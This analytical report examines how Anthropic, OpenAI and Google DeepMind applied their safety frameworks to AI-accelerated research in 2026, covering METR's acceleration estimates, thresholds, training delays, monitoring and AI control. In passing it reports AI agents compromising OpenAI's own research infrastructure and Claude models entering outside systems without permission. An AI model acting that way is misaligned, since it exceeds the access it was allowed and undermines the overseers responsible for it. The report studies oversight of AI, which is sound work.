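METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which could make 1.4 misleading. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared it with the average over 19 months. If Anthropic had improved faster than that average during an earlier stretch, the increase would be smaller by the policy's measure.

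Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made that much harder to argue. He added that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another reported trying many more ideas because AI had removed the day or two of work that each had needed. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, so the 80% estimate is much less certain than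 the finding that progress had sped up.

The public also can't see most of the evidence behind these judgements. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since a safety report that helped rivals move faster would defeat part of its purpose. But METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

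### Why doubled progress implies a much larger speed-up in labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. She also argued that if AI had doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work far more.

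She starts with a standard way of describing a model's capabilities:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

Compute multipliers are algorithmic improvements that get more out of the same chips. In the example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that pace, the gain in one year is 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Algorithmic progress must therefore triple for overall progress to double. Cotra thought 2.5 to 3 times was reasonable, and used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

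Algorithmic research needs experiments as well as labour. She then assumed that the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery depends on the square root of each. If the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace requires nine times the labour (3²). Her range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace then takes more and more labour, but the company can't hire much faster than before. Cotra guessed that after several months of accelerated progress, AI must be making researchers about 10 times as productive. She compared this to each researcher getting ten days for every day in the outside world, which is worth more than ten extra colleagues because colleagues have to coordinate.

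The result depends heavily on how much faster progress really is. The table applies the first two steps to METR's figures, assuming that computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (METR would not have been surprised) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
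| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times (METR's main analysis) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times (METR would not have been surprised) | 5 times | 25 times |

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in METR's main analysis, the figure of 7.8 falls to about 6. In his December post on measuring capabilities, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years, which is another reason for a lower figure. If algorithms normally contribute three times as much growth as computing power, they need to improve only about 2.3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and the labour needed falls from 9 times to about 5.4 times.

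Kwa's formula from July gives a similar answer when applied to the same question. Cotra's argument requires algorithmic research to go three times as fast, which under the formula takes about 7.4 times as much labour. Doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much. The two researchers disagree more about how fast Anthropic's research is going than about how research works.

Cotra supported her figure of 10 with informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Staff voted with emoji, and METR called the result very loose evidence. Brinsa objected that someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can all fail. Kwa had put the gain from coding agents at about 2.5 times in the second quarter of 2026. A rise to 10 in about half a year would be extraordinary,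 even with better models. Cotra's argument gives good reason to expect a gain well above 2, but the figure of 10 is much less well supported.

### The threshold met on expected progress

On November 10 Anthropic amended its prospectus again and disclosed that it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace and on what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The company also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

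A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had described that model as below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are compatible. Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, but the company can also meet the threshold if it observes or expects that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Because an expectation is enough, Anthropic could act before the evidence was complete.

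Relying on a forecast was a better way to apply the rule than waiting for benchmarks, because by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to examine. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not discuss, and Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

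The public learned from a document written for prospective shareholders that Anthropic had reached a safety threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### What the policy required next

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) links the threshold to plans dating from February for security research, alignment testing and logs of all critical AI development. Anthropic had already completed one of the planned items, a search for ways around its own safeguards, in October.

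The policy also requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model above the threshold. The company could argue that no existing model counts yet, because the November determination rested on future models. But the plan for this threshold commits the company to at least one external reviewer either way, so refusing a review would be hard to defend.

A stricter rule applies if Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals would create much of that risk without it. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must then also approve the risk report, along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This rule could stop a project only if the trustees or directors were willing to overrule management.

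None of these rules required a delay. The policy requires one only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors can make a strong case for their safety. Neither condition is likely to have applied, since Amodei describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, and no company earned more than a C+ in the summer's AI Safety Index.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model crossed AI R&D-5 while the company's security was below ASL-4. Anthropic might have argued that the rule covered existing models and not forecasts, but that would have delayed the pause only until one of the expected models arrived.

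### The steps of November 30

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed a pretraining run from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting text. The company also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It moved more than 100 staff and began working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

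Depending on the exact dates, the run starts one to three months late. At twice the old pace, stopping all research for two months would lose as much progress as a four-month stop would have before. But Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms during the delay and use the improvements in January, which recovers part of the lost time. Kaplan's finding that algorithms have driven most recent progress suggests that this part could be large.

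The 14-day wait is shorter, but it deals more directly with recursive self-improvement because it gives people time to examine a model before that model can influence its successors. If Anthropic finishes a new frontier model every three months, the wait takes up about 15% of the cycle. That share rises to almost half if faster research cuts the cycle to one month. A fixed wait therefore holds the company back more as research speeds up, which would also give it more reason to end the trial. Older models can continue their research during the wait, so Anthropic gives up only the extra help that the new one would have provided.

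### Did the policy cause the delay?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the measures "voluntary and unilateral". He describes them as first steps towards following the principles of a federal law he proposes in the same essay, and he hopes to formalise them over time. On December 2 Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, so the 14-day wait had not become one of its rules.

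The threshold can't be the reason for the embedded evaluators, because Amodei had committed Anthropic to them earlier in the autumn. By then METR had been studying the company's internal data for weeks.

The delay is a stronger candidate for a case in which a voluntary policy constrained a lab. Anthropic postponed a run planned for the month in which it determined that it had met the threshold, and its policy says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. But management was already thinking about the pace of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that on October 19 the company set a goal of producing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15. The determination may have turned an existing intention to delay into a decision, or Anthropic may have decided to delay before it made the determination.

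Security is another possible reason for the two-week check. Claude models had entered outside systems without permission that summer, and a model that can do this could also tamper with its successors' training, so a check makes sense whatever the pace of progress. The August risk report already had a section on reviewing models before internal deployment, so some of the 14 days may cover checks the company would have made anyway.

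Legal exposure explains why Anthropic disclosed the risks better than it explains why the company delayed the training run. Securities law required Anthropic to tell investors honestly about serious risks, and the company warned them that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude took on more of the work. The law did not require Anthropic to reduce that danger, although a company that has given such a warning has an obvious reason to show that it is responding.

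Public pressure had also been building since the July letter, and METR's findings added to it. The threshold contributed too. Without a published threshold at a factor of 2, METR's figure of 1.97 would have had little significance, and there would have been no determination to disclose in the prospectus. The policy allowed Anthropic to carry on as before but made it embarrassing to do so.

The most likely explanation is that management chose to wait until January under pressure that the policy had helped to create. If so, the policy constrained Anthropic a little, but less than a rule would have, because management could decide against a delay next time.

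### The critics and Amodei's reply

Much of the criticism in November concerned secrecy. Brinsa argued that when a model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen before the company discloses an advance. On this view, METR's investigation came late and showed the public too little. The journalist Kelsey Piper wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supported the idea and wanted legislators to see the full report and learn everything else Amodei knew about the subject.

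Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. That is a fair reason not to publish the details, but a weaker one for keeping them from a congressional committee, which can hear evidence in private.

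Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, and accepted the redactions if it could not have happened without them. He objected more to what the labs were doing. He thought full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continued, that it would probably go very badly, and that the labs could choose to stop.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology can do great good. He believes people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he is now convinced that the industry must slow down enough to get through the coming period safely.

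He also acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field, even if it uses its position to spread better safety practices. He writes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The delay is a better answer to the critics than this general defence, because one can at least try to estimate how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. His promise to stop is much weaker, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe and he names no finding that would change their minds.

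### What outsiders can check

The delay at the imaginary company Tarn could be measured because outside reviewers published the planned and actual dates. Anthropic's November date came from Anthropic itself, and outsiders can't see when a pretraining run begins. The run might also have slipped for other reasons, such as a chip shortage or a bug. Someone who saw the schedule before the company decided to delay the run could settle much of this.

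Embedded evaluators are well placed to provide that kind of evidence. One of the most useful facts METR obtained was the date each internal model became available to most employees. To check the 14-day wait, an evaluator would need a similar date and the date the model first worked on a successor. Publishing these dates wouldn't reveal how the model works, so Anthropic's main argument for redaction hardly applies. Embedding evaluators will be much less useful if they can see such dates but not publish them.

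In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web put the number of chats at 133 million. Anthropic had wanted this protection and had told the public about it, but didn't notice the gap for most of a year. A two-week wait that slows the company's own researchers would be at least as easy to let lapse, even if the company intends to keep it.

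Rivals have offered plans and shared pledges, but none of these commits a rival to its own delay. The common limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November would apply once the labs had agreed on them. Amodei points out that the White House accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, but each signatory chooses its own auditor. Kaplan's December post may help with a joint scheme by showing what it would have to measure. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. A limit on computing power alone could therefore miss much of the progress it was meant to slow.

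Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, by which time the postponed run should have started. If the report describes the 14-day wait as a safeguard, Anthropic's policy will require the company to act as described or report any important change.

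## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its plan for an automated researcher

Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026 although its policy didn't require a delay. OpenAI's written rule is stricter. If a model can do AI research without people, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has worked out suitable safeguards. OpenAI also wants to build a full automated researcher by March 2028, which would be very close to the kind of model that requires a halt.

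### From model autonomy to self-improvement

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, and called it a "living document". The framework rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories. One of these, model autonomy, covered a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help, to steal its own weights, or to do AI research alone.

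OpenAI first revised the framework in April 2025. It gave self-improvement its own category and moved self-replication to a group of "research" categories, which have no thresholds. It also stopped distinguishing low from medium risk, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported, and kept only the High and Critical levels.

| | Model autonomy, December 2023 | AI self-improvement, April 2025 |
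|---|---|---|
| High | The model can do new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a working codebase, such as an OpenAI code change | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Required at High | No release unless safeguards bring the risk down to medium | Strong security for the model |
| Critical | The model can survive and copy itself, steal its own weights, or do AI research fully autonomously, such as finding a way to halve the computing power that training needs | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months |
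| Required at Critical | No further development unless safeguards bring the risk down to high | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relaxed the rule on release by allowing the company to deploy a model rated High if it judges that it has reduced the risks enough. Two months earlier, in a progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) had repeated that it could deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place.

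High also became harder to reach. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the first models launched under the new text, a day after publishing it, and reported in their system card that neither reached High for self-improvement. One of its tests asked models to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff. The 2023 text gave this kind of code change as an example of what a High model could do, so a model that did well on the test might have faced a ban on release. There is a reasonable case for the new wording, because a model can complete isolated code changes without speeding up a lab much. But it is harder to apply than the old example, which an engineer could check in an afternoon, because there is no standard way to compare a model with a mid-career colleague.

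### What High and Critical would change

A High rating for self-improvement requires fewer safeguards than a High rating for cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis of the 2025 text, explains that High capability in cybersecurity calls for security controls, safeguards against misuse when OpenAI releases the model, and probably safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when many staff use it. High capability in self-improvement calls only for the security controls.

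These controls, like the security that Anthropic required at AI R&D-4, don't limit how much research a model does inside the company. They would also have added little by the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, which meant the framework already required security controls for that model. So OpenAI could have declared the threshold crossed and carried on much as before.

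OpenAI's Critical level is much harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's policy applies when the pace of AI progress doubles, whereas the Critical level requires progress to be five times as fast. By the formula Kwa used, with computing power fixed, making progress five times as fast takes about 19 times as much research labour (5^(1/0.55)), compared with 3.5 times for a doubling.

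The fivefold test is also a lagging indicator, with the same delay as a benchmark trend. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a new generation, and making such a step in four weeks as an example of a fivefold speed-up. If OpenAI takes "several months" to mean three, it would have built three new generations of models by the time it could apply the test, which would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace. The other route to Critical, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but the framework includes no test score for it.

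If OpenAI reached Critical, it would have to halt development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. Now that Anthropic's pause commitment is gone, this is one of the strongest requirements in any lab's policy. But OpenAI sets the standard for ending the halt. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide whether to go ahead. The halt could last a week or a year, depending on how strict a standard they approve.

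### The competitor clause

The 2025 revision also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that this meant OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the revision as a whole, though several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

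These conditions are stricter than they first appear. A lab wanting an excuse to race would find it awkward to announce that it was lowering its safeguards. But the clause is hard to apply to automated research. Labs run their research agents internally, so OpenAI might have only rumours about what a rival's agents could do. It would also have to decide whether a second self-improving AI system adds meaningfully to the danger from the first. Once one lab has a runaway system, a rival can easily argue that its own adds little danger.

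### The research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. By its definition, an intern is a system that people direct and that can finish clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

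In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described the figure as three days of research output, but it measures only how long the agents ran, so eight hours spent on a useless experiment count as a full workday.

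OpenAI's other figures are a better measure of what the agents could do. From January to July, their success rate generally rose at several levels of task difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

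OpenAI compared its agents with an intern rather than with the mid-career engineer who defines its High level, and it mentioned the Preparedness Framework only in connection with cybersecurity. A system that can finish several days of a skilled researcher's work is arguably close to High. But the High level depends on what the model does for every researcher, and OpenAI's staff used agents very unevenly. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. The frequent interventions are another reason to doubt that the typical researcher had an assistant equivalent to a good engineer.

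OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, provided more data, including researchers' views on AI and the company's own capability index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used this data to argue that forecasters exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compared estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 times the figure in OpenAI's internal record, which also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Some gap is expected because real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but one this large suggests that a benchmark alone would be a poor basis for declaring a model High or Critical.

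The target for March 2028 is closer to the Critical level. According to Kahn, the planned system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI says its automated researcher would work under human supervision, and the system wouldn't have to be superhuman to meet the target, so the company could meet it without crossing the threshold. But OpenAI would then be relying on a fairly narrow gap between a system that does a researcher's job and one that does it better than any person.

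OpenAI also admits that it doesn't know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It promises to respond to unacceptable risks, including by "slowing or stopping" development. As with Amodei's promise to stop, the company's own leaders decide what counts as unacceptable.

### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI has had to apply the Critical level in cybersecurity, which gives some idea of what it would do about self-improvement. Its response began on July 20, 2026, after it discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure in the Hugging Face incident. It shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model learns from rewards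 for successful work.

Outside experts thought the incident itself should have counted as Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if it didn't cross the line, OpenAI needed "to say much more about what's going on". OpenAI had previously rated its models no higher than High for hacking, but on August 7 it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in a different model, Astra. It moved Astra's training and testing to more secure computers and paused the work that couldn't yet meet the new standard.

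OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that these measures came with "great cost and delays to frontier research". At the time, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring, which used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored AI work used. If the monitoring system flags a serious breach and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. This rule covers training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol models, so it applies to some of the agents that could one day do the company's research.

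The framework did not cause all of this. Almost any company would shut down a system that had just broken into the company's infrastructure, and the two-week pause began before OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical. The extra restrictions of August 7 are better evidence of the framework's effect, because OpenAI imposed them on one model as a direct result of the framework's threshold. However, a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so OpenAI also had a legal reason to comply.

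The restrictions slowed work on Astra more than they slowed OpenAI as a whole. In the following week, the company cut the processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59.2%. It assigned 17.2% more to other models, which offset about 85% of the cut. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the processors in the analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI itself said that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

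Switching to a weaker model matters less for hacking, since that model is less able to break into other companies. With automated research, the concern is how fast the whole lab improves its models. If OpenAI restricted one research agent and gave its processors to another that was almost as good, research might hardly slow. A halt would have to cover the company's total use of computing power to have much effect, but the framework's thresholds apply to individual models.

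On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical for cybersecurity, the first the company had rated at that level. OpenAI began releasing it within days, with stronger safeguards, about four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical. OpenAI may have done the necessary security work in that time, but the episode suggests that it treats a Critical rating more as a reason to build safeguards quickly than as a reason to stop for long.

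OpenAI is also rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had begun the rewrite because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI could drop its duty to halt, as Anthropic did at a similar point, though OpenAI's later statements suggest a stricter framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument like those that nuclear plants and aircraft makers produce. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to put it into practice.

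Who will enforce the new text is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### The pretraining-loss record

On November 22, OpenAI released data that bears on how fast its models are improving. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. A model predicts text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and its loss is the average surprise at the correct token:

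loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave each correct token. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI published the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

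Loss is a poor measure of a new generation of models under the framework, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. The framework's own example of a new generation is a step to o3 from another model that OpenAI had trained heavily with reinforcement learning. If OpenAI did measure generations by loss, it might already have met the Critical level's test of speed, because the sevenfold speedup exceeds the fivefold threshold and had lasted for about nine months.

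Under the framework, it also matters whether a model caused the faster progress. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user gw (2026) offered an explanation in which AI plays little part. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, gw wrote, and then applied two years of human research all at once. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model known as Spud in similar terms around March, just after the lines in METR's chart diverge. The company could then train several larger models in quick succession with computing power it already had. This explanation is plausible for a burst lasting about six months, but it would become much less plausible if loss kept falling at the new rate through 2027.

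The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no comparable break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed in December to explain the discrepancy. Models may differ in how well they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem, an ability that loss doesn't measure.

So the record doesn't show that OpenAI has crossed its threshold. The answer depends heavily on the measure, and the framework doesn't specify which one to use. OpenAI's progress looks seven times as fast on one chart and close to its old trend on another.

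Pachocki's proposal for common limits could settle part of this, because every lab can calculate its loss. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures and agreed that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But a limit on loss would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Labs could also use the wait to invent better training methods, as Anthropic's staff can during their own delay. Even so, publishing the data was a more concrete step than most pledges, and Pachocki acknowledged that it helps competitors see where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* for sharing the data "at a real cost to itself".

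### Why OpenAI wants governments to decide

OpenAI's official position is that democratic governments should set the rules for automated research. It argues that if self-improving AI could transform everyone's life, or go badly wrong for everyone, a company has no right to settle the matter alone. People can't make that decision without knowing what happens inside the labs, so OpenAI wants the law to require it and its rivals to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

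The second part of the argument concerns competition. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that labs should act together to slow the frontier, while governments change the incentives and help monitor each lab. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* adds common measurements and incident reports, with the United States taking the lead. In an earlier statement, OpenAI asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached self-improving systems. Kahn reported that Pachocki went further in September, calling for both a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory rules.

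The case for public rules is strong, and the record of voluntary pledges supports it, but OpenAI's conduct is only partly consistent with its calls for such rules. The company chose the 2028 target itself and is pursuing it while governments consider what to do. Its first goal includes building an automated researcher, using it to work on alignment, and keeping people involved in the process. OpenAI also opposed California's 2024 bill on safety plans, although a company can support regulation and still object to a particular law. Asking for rules constrains OpenAI little until a government agrees to set them. If the company wanted democratic approval before automating its research, it could promise not to pass a stated level of automation until a government had set rules for it.

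### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

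The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A lab has good reason to control who tells outsiders about unreleased models, but an employee who breaks a disclosure rule can still be raising a real concern. Without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious leak or an ordinary conversation with an evaluator.

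The effect on outside checking depends only partly on who is right. METR's investigation of Anthropic relied partly on employees, who could explain what the internal data left out. OpenAI staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with METR may say less, even if the rules allow them to speak. OpenAI could reassure them by agreeing with evaluators in advance on what staff may discuss, and publishing the agreement.

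Six weeks after the dismissals, METR analysed the loss record using data that OpenAI chose to publish. Asking the people who trained the models would help to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from two years of delayed human research.

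## Google DeepMind and the other companies: did stronger policies spread?

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their work in 2026, partly because of their own policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has long argued that such restraint spreads. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company that adopts a safety practice puts pressure on its rivals to copy it, because customers and recruits may otherwise think them careless. If he is right, other companies should have written stricter rules on automated research after Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and then acted on those rules. Google DeepMind is a good test because it competes directly with both labs and has detailed rules on automated research.

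### Google's two research levels

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It was the third leading AI company to adopt such a policy, according to the online analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The fourth version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* is dated April 17, 2026. Two of its capability thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels, concern machine-learning research.

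A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. The wording leaves open whether replacing one small team would be enough.

The acceleration level is vaguer than Anthropic's threshold. Google gives no figure for "substantially" and no dates for "historical", so if progress sped up by half, the company could decide either that the level had been reached or that it hadn't. A model also reaches the level only after Google has used it and the pace of progress has changed. To get earlier notice, Google sets alert thresholds below each level, and it may use records of its own research as well as tests to judge where it stands.

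Google recommends a degree of security on RAND's scale for each capability level. For acceleration, it recommends level 3, which may include requiring more than one person to access the model weights. For automation, it recommends level 4, which may also include isolating the weights further and protecting data centres better. Google stopped at level 3 for acceleration partly because it expects faster research to come from models combined with tools and workflows, so someone who stole only the weights would gain less.

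Other safeguards govern how Google uses the model. Before releasing a model at either level, or putting it to "high-risk" use inside the company, staff must write a safety case and an internal body must accept the remaining risk. The safeguards can include monitoring the model and limiting what it can access. Google's rule is stricter than OpenAI's, which requires only security controls when a model is rated High in self-improvement. It also suits the danger better, because an agent can run experiments inside Google without ever being released to the public.

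But Google doesn't need the safety case for "further development", so it can keep training a model that has reached either level while staff work out how to use it safely. The rule could therefore delay a research agent's work without delaying the next training run.

The security levels are also only recommendations. Google may use a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. This competitor clause is hard to apply because labs keep their security measures secret. If every lab had the same clause, all of them could stay at the level of the least careful lab. Google notes that its actual security may often exceed its recommendations.

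### Four versions in two years

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists research as one of the framework's original areas of concern, along with autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* records that the February 2025 version covered deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. With version 3.0 that September, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures.

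Version 3.1 merged the rules on research with those on misalignment, which makes sense because a model with harmful aims could do great damage by helping to build its successor. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not yet severe. A model reaches one of these levels when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model undermining human control. Google must then periodically assess the danger, including from internal use. This may be the most useful change for automated research, because an agent could reach that level well before it made research much faster.

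According to the online analysis, version 3.1 is an improvement, but its governance section is thin. The section is a few sentences long and names no officer or committee. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve such decisions, and at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews them, so outsiders at least know who is responsible.

### Gemini's assessments and the November interview

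Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report it had promised to publish with new models. About two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the White House and at an international summit. Google later reported that the model had reached none of the company's critical levels, including those for machine-learning research. The results were reassuring about the model, but Google published them after people were already using it.

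Reporting has since become more regular. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed machine-learning research as an area of concern. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the first Gemini 4 model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent outside testing and "AI control", measures to monitor and restrict a model that might act against its developers.

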